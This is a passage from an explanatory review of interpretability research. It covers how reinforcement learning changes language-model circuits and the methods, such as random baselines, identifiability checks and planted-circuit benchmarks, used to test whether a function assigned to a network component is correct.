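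*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used attribution patching to estimate how much each connection between a model's layers affects the output. It compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each pair being one model before and after its last stage of training. In the three pairs where that stage used GRPO or PPO, a similar algorithm, the average connection usually had a larger estimated effect afterwards, and the effects were spread more evenly across connections. In one pair, the average effect rose by 4 to 19% on a set of maths problems, depending on how much of each answer the researchers analysed.

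The fourth pair showed no consistent strengthening. Its algorithm, DPO, trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers that are mostly collected in advance, so the model learns much less from its own attempts. This may explain the difference, but the fourth pair also came from a different family of models.

### New attention heads, or old ones?

Language models also contain attention heads, units that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied heads in Qwen3 models, which can reason at length before answering or answer directly. To request a direct answer, the software puts an empty reasoning section in the prompt.

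Zhu and colleagues trained three of these models by GRPO in direct mode only. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 17% to 43% on competition problems. Its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and more often included words such as "wait". The original model already scored 74% when it reasoned at length, so reinforcement learning might just have brought this long reasoning into direct mode.

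They tested this by cross-model patching, which runs the original and trained models on the same text and copies activations from one to the other. At each layer, they found eight directions that captured the difference between the original model's two modes. When the trained model answered with the original's values along these directions, its accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original scored 18.9% in this test, so the change removed 75% of the trained model's gain. Replacing the values along the eight directions in which activations varied most removed only 22%. Copying the trained model's values into the original gave the original half of the gain.

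The researchers then looked for the heads responsible. In the original model, they blocked attention to the empty section in the 5% of heads that attended to it most. This moved the model's activations 78% of the way towards reasoning mode, compared with 3% for randomly chosen heads. Copying the output of one head from the trained model into the original reproduced 44% of the shift that reinforcement learning had caused along this direction. In the smallest model, one head reproduced 54%. These heads were among those that had attended most strongly to the empty section before training.

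Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have weakened an existing signal that kept the model in direct mode, without having to build a reasoning module. But the single-head test measured activations on fixed text, so it doesn't show how much accuracy depended on that head.

Zhu and colleagues also found evidence of where the change came from. The reward depended only on the final answer, but correct answers tended to resemble reasoning mode more than wrong answers to the same question did. A single training step on 2,990 answers from the original model moved the model slightly towards reasoning mode. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among answers to the same question, the step moved the model slightly away from reasoning mode.

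In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) used attribution to find the most important connections in a model before and after training. They called an attention head emergent if it appeared among these connections only after training. Supervised fine-tuning produced many emergent heads, most of which stayed. GRPO produced few, and these came and went as the reward fluctuated.

The evidence that emergent heads perform reasoning is mixed, because suppressing them lowered accuracy in some tests and raised it in others. Park and colleagues lesioned emergent heads in two models that had learned from a stronger model's answers. Accuracy on a 30-problem competition fell from 30.0% to 26.6% in the smaller model, a difference of one problem, and rose from 40.0% to 53.3% in the larger one. They also took heads that had emerged early in a GRPO run and halved their output in the original model.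 Accuracy on the competition fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, but accuracy on another set of maths problems rose from 56% to 63%.

"Emergent" may also be too strong a word, because a head that was slightly below the cut-off before training and slightly above it afterwards would count as new. Park and colleagues analysed each model on the openings of the kind of answer that model gives, so some heads may have appeared because the text was different.

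### Comparing the results

These studies appear to disagree about how much reinforcement learning changes, but they measured different things:

| Study | Models and training | Measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Mainly 1.5 billion parameters; 600 steps, then 2,000 more | Average activation of features | Formatting first, some reasoning later |
| Cai and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion; finished runs and intermediate copies | Weights | One dominant pattern per matrix |
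| Zhang and colleagues | About 7 billion; finished runs | Estimated effects of connections | Stronger and more evenly spread |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1.7 to 8 billion; 67 steps for the largest | Activations and attention heads | More use of an existing mode |
| Park and colleagues | 1.5 billion; at least 2,500 steps | Heads above a cut-off | A few heads that come and go |

The low-rank updates are compatible with the widespread strengthening, because a simple change to the weights can strengthen many connections. For example, if a change doubles the output of one unit that feeds a hundred others, all hundred connections carry a stronger signal.

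The starting model matters too. Du and colleagues began with a model that marked only 9% of its answers, so it could earn a lot of reward by learning the format. The Qwen3 models had an unused reasoning mode and changed a great deal in only 67 steps. The length of training therefore can't explain every difference, although it clearly mattered within Du and colleagues' experiment.

It remains uncertain whether longer training builds new abilities. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that another small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. But nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics and from models much smaller than the leading ones, so we can infer little from it about long training on tasks that the original model can almost never do.

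### When the model has to act

The tasks above each end with an answer. Functions are harder to assign in an agent that uses tools, because it sees the result of each action before choosing the next. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it used live websites. At each step, the prompt listed the actions available on the page, but 32.6% of the agent's 2,071 actions weren't on the list. For example, when it had to find a particular car on a dealer's website, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist.

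Attribution patching needs two prompts that differ in one relevant respect, like the sums Han and colleagues used. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list. This led to an invented action in only 38% of cases. The two runs also diverged after one step, so the researchers could no longer compare them.

The agent didn't always get its information from the same place. When the list was the only source, corrupting it often changed the agent's choice. But in about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from the record of its earlier actions. Testing only those steps would suggest that the agent doesn't need the list.

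Nor could the researchers trace the invented actions to a few components. Their best combination of changes to attention heads and other parts corrected 8.9% of these actions and spoiled 2.4% of valid ones. A probe did much better. It could predict an invented action before the agent had written anything, with a score of 0.80 on the scale where 0.5 is chance. Changing the activations along the direction of another probe, trained at the point where the agent begins to name a page element, corrected up to 85% of invented actions and spoiled 7% of valid ones. (A corrected action was one on the list, which isn't necessarily the one the task required.)

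One possible explanation is that many components each add a little to this direction. If fifty components each supplied 2% of the signal, changing one would barely affect the decision, but changing their sum could reverse it. Researchers could then control the behaviour without knowing which components produced it.

Even the direction's function is uncertain. When Aghzal and colleagues presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in the JSON data format, the probes became much less accurate and changing the activations corrected far fewer actions. The direction must have depended partly on how the list was written, so "about to invent an action" is too general a label for it. The researchers also had no copy of the model from before its final training, so they could not tell whether reinforcement learning contributed to the failure.

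## How can one tell whether an assigned function is correct?

The label "about to invent an action" proved too general when Aghzal and colleagues changed the format of the prompt. Researchers can look for such failures by asking what else should be true if a label is right.

### Four tests for one module

Suppose a simulated robot has learned by trial and error to collect litter in a building. It gains a point for each piece and loses 50 points if its battery runs out, so it has to visit a charger. Researchers find eight units that become active shortly before each visit. When they lesion these units, the robot runs out of power in 42% of runs instead of 2%. They conclude that the group detects a low battery and sends the robot to the charger.

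If researchers have correctly labelled the function of a group of units in a robot, they should be able to predict the effects of interventions they have not yet tried. The lesion that suggested the label can't confirm it, because other labels fit the result just as well. For example, the group might slow the robot down to save power, rather than send it to the charger. To test this, the researchers could record the group's activations when the battery is low and copy them into the robot when the battery is full. The robot should then head for the charger. If it only slows down, the label is wrong. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues followed the same principle when they predicted the effects of new combinations of lesions.

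The group should also matter more than random groups of the same size. If lesioning eight random units from the same layer typically leaves the robot without power in 40% of runs, the original result is hardly evidence about these eight in particular. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a standard formula for comparisons of this kind:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random comparisons and k is the number with an effect at least as large as the real one. If none of 19 random groups does as much damage, p is 1/20, or 0.05. This would show that the group matters, but a group that controlled the robot's wheels would pass too.

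In a 2009 experiment, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they had tested many locations without correcting for chance. Studies of neural networks can produce similar false findings. Probes trained on each layer of BERT, a language network, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing. But at no layer did they do significantly better than the same probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

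The label should also hold in new situations. If the robot's battery always lasted 200 steps during training, the group could be a timer that ignores the battery. With a battery that lasts 400 steps, a timer would send the robot back with about half its charge left.

Training more robots from different random weights shows whether a similar group usually develops, which is a slightly different question from whether the label is correct for the first robot. If most of them develop one, as happened with the Sokoban networks, the researchers can make a claim about robots trained this way. If none do, the label may still be correct, because the first robot may have found an unusual solution.

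If the assigned function is correct, a different method should also lead to it. Researchers could identify the group from correlations instead of weights, or replace its activations with values from another moment instead of the average. If the group then seems to have a different function, such as avoiding obstacles, the first label may have depended on the method.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reviewed the field's standards and recommended similar checks. They also recommend measuring specificity, which is the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested. If the lesion changes recharging by 40 percentage points, collisions by 6 and litter collection by 4, its specificity is 40/50, or 0.8. (A robot without power collects nothing, so the researchers should measure litter collection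 only while the battery lasts.)

The review also covers completeness, or how much of a behaviour the identified parts account for. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit (a set of parts and connections that together produce a behaviour) is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. They report that many studies leave out basic comparisons or show only examples where the method works. They also acknowledge that nobody has a principled threshold for passing these tests, and that running all of them on a large model may cost too much.

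### How much the method matters

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much an explanation depends on how the analysis is done. The language model GPT-2 small completed sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the park, and Ben gave the ball to", where the right answer is Anna. Mahale varied seven choices that researchers make when they search for a circuit, including the search method, the replacement for missing activity and the score used to judge the result. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers mattered most and how many components took part.

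Two analyses chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of analyses) placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) placed it mainly in the late layers. The choice of score had the most influence, but even when two analyses used the same score, they disagreed 59% of the time.

Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, looking only at the layers they pointed to, 27% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits. The methods were therefore detecting something real, but a single analysis could easily have given the wrong layers. The study covered one model and one task.

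Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. Circuits found with common tokens had different connections from circuits found with rare ones. But the connections specific to one kind of token also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues applied them to small networks trained on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference.

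Mahale's circuits, by contrast, were almost unrelated in both function and connections. This may be because Makou and colleagues changed only the tokens and repeated the search with the same algorithm, while Mahale also changed the algorithm, the type of lesion and the score. Researchers who find two different modules for the same behaviour should therefore check whether each can perform the other's function before concluding that the agent has two mechanisms.

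### When several explanations fit

A question about a network is identifiable if the available kind of evidence can single out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem of identifiability with a tiny network whose input, X, is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

A common way to test an explanation is to set every part it leaves out to 0 and see whether the output stays the same. "A does the work" passes this test, and so do "B does the work" and "both do". Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. The researchers can separate the three by forcing one unit to be 1 while the input is 0:

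| Explanation | Predicted output, nothing forced | Predicted output, A forced to 1 | Predicted output, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does the work | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B does the work | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both do | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Actual output** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

Only "both do" matches the network. The right interventions are easy to choose here because we know how the network works. In a larger network, two redundant parts might differ only in certain situations, and researchers would have to find those situations.

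Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and calculated XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either case.

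Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that still calculated XOR with the rest of the network removed. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a series of logical operations, or 45,543 in total. They then started from two ways of calculating XOR and looked for neurons that matched the steps of each. In 159 matches, including some for each way, the neurons responded to interventions exactly as the steps would. Interventions settled the question about A and B, but here many rival explanations passed the intervention test.

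The numbers are large partly because researchers have to decide which activations mean "yes". Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes whether at least one input is 1 if activations above 0.5 mean "yes", but whether both are 1 if only activations above 1.5 do.

As Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer of their networks from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Networks that learned several logical operations at once had fewer interpretations, although the number stopped falling significantly after four operations. Having many tasks may therefore rule out some explanations of an agent, but most agents have far more units than these networks.

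### Choosing between them

One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it is useful. Someone who only wants to send the robot to its charger on command doesn't need to know whether the eight units measure charge or time, because activating them works either way, but someone who plans to fit a larger battery does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that success on a practical test supports a stronger claim only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal.

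Another response is to add criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with two published analyses of the same model that proposed inconsistent mechanisms. They suggest choosing between such explanations partly by simplicity, partly by how well each predicts data that nobody had when it was proposed, and partly by how hard it is to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise:

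log(accuracy) − complexity

Suppose the researchers change their label to "detects a low battery, except in the east wing". The exception makes the label more complex, so it has to improve the predictions enough to be worth including.

Simplicity alone was not enough to identify a single explanation in the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, and it isn't enough to choose between A and B. Predicting new data is a better criterion because a wrong explanation can fail it, but the new data must include situations in which the competing explanations make different predictions. If several explanations still fit, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. For the tiny network, a researcher who had only run the common test should report that either unit is enough to produce the output.

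### Networks with planted mechanisms

Researchers can also test their methods on networks whose mechanisms they already know, as Jonas and Kording did with a processor. Tracr, a tool from 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. But in *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that these networks are very unlike trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and no features are in superposition.

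Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers to contain known circuits, nearly all taken from Tracr programs. They assigned each step of a program to a part of the new network and trained it as follows:

1. Run the program on two inputs, copy one intermediate value from the second run into the first, and record the output.
2. Make the same swap in the matching part of the network, and train the network to give the same output.
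3. Swap the activations of a part outside the circuit, and train the network not to change its output.
4. Train the network to give the right output when nothing has been swapped.

Two methods did best in their tests on 16 of these networks. One removes connections step by step if the output hardly changes, and the other is a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients. Ordinary attribution patching did poorly.

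*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scored a wider range of methods on a single planted circuit. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5. Random rankings scored 0.44. The best method, which also used integrated gradients, scored 0.81, and ordinary attribution patching scored 0.73. Measuring the exact effect of replacing each connection's signal scored only 0.28, perhaps because it was so slow that the researchers used fewer examples, or because it changed one connection at a time. Yet on GPT-2, whose true circuit is unknown, the connections chosen by this exact method reproduced the model's behaviour slightly better than those chosen by any other method. Reproducing a model's behaviour may therefore be weak evidence that a method has found the right connections.

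Combining methods seems to help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that some of the most effective entries in a later competition based on this benchmark combined several methods or discarded components with unstable effects.

Success on planted circuits may not carry over to self-organised modules. Each InterpBench network is very small and runs one algorithm, whereas an agent's units may serve several functions at once. Step 3 also gives the circuit an unusually clear boundary by training everything outside it to have no effect. Each part of the circuit must have an accurate short description because it carries out a step that somebody wrote, but a module in an agent may not have one.

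Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks won't work on leading language models. This is plausible, but a failure isn't conclusive. Attribution patching, for example, relies on gradients, which were very small here, possibly because the networks had been trained so thoroughly. The planted answers are also imperfect, since some parts outside the circuits affected the output when the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them.

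### Compensation after a lesion

A network can make up for a lesion immediately, without any further training. Suppose the robot's battery sensor gives s = 1 when the battery is low, and two units work as follows:

A = s

B = max(0, s − A)

signal to return = A + B

B is a backup that A normally keeps silent. With a low battery, lesions have these effects:

| Lesion | A | B | Signal to return |
|---|---|---|---|
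| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lesioning A changes nothing because B takes over during the same forward pass (a single run of signals from input to output). Researchers call this the hydra effect in language models. Two redundant smell detectors would both be active all the time, but B responds only when A is lesioned, so recordings from the intact robot would never show B responding.

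To measure what A normally does, researchers can lesion it while holding B at its usual value of 0. The signal then disappears. Shapley values would show that both units can produce the signal, but they would give each unit 1/2, even though B does nothing while A works. A correct description of this robot needs both results.

An agent can also compensate over several steps. A robot that misses its signal to return might still come across the charger while looking for litter. Researchers who look only at whether it recharged would underestimate the damage.

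### Labels from people and from AI

People often label a module by looking at when it is most active. In the robot, this might always be near the end of a run, when the battery is low but little litter is left either. Two people who watch the same ten recordings may both write "low battery", so their agreement is weak evidence that the label is right. Barez and colleagues suggest testing whether people can predict a network's behaviour in new cases better with the explanation than without it. If they guess the robot's next destination correctly 70% of the time with the label and 68% without it, the label has barely improved their predictions.

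A label can sound sensible even when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights.

AI systems can label far more parts than people can, but they make similar mistakes. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 84 of the InterpBench circuits, which had 163 components. For each component, the agent examined its activity, proposed a function, and tested the proposal with interventions, trying again if the test refuted it. Finally, the agent assigned the component one of five general roles and described its specific function.

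| Language model | Correct role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct description of the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The accuracy on roles is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44% of the components. The descriptions were harder, and an agent would score 0.5 if every description were only partly correct. Two language models judged the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score. These scores agreed well with human ratings of a sample. Stronger models have appeared since, so the results probably understate what agents can do now.

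The three stronger models usually proposed functions that fitted what they had observed. They made mistakes more often when testing those functions, because their plans were incomplete, their code failed or they never settled on an answer. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude. The agents that Du and Chung set to work on a Sokoban network had a similar weakness.

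Khan and colleagues also tried two of the models on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a language model trained in the usual way. Claude explained eight of the ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. But other researchers had already published an analysis of this circuit, so the models may have reproduced some of the answers from memory. Khan and colleagues had left a famous circuit out of their main test for the same reason. A newly found module has no published analysis, so an agent's success on well-known circuits may be a poor guide to how far to trust its labels for new modules.
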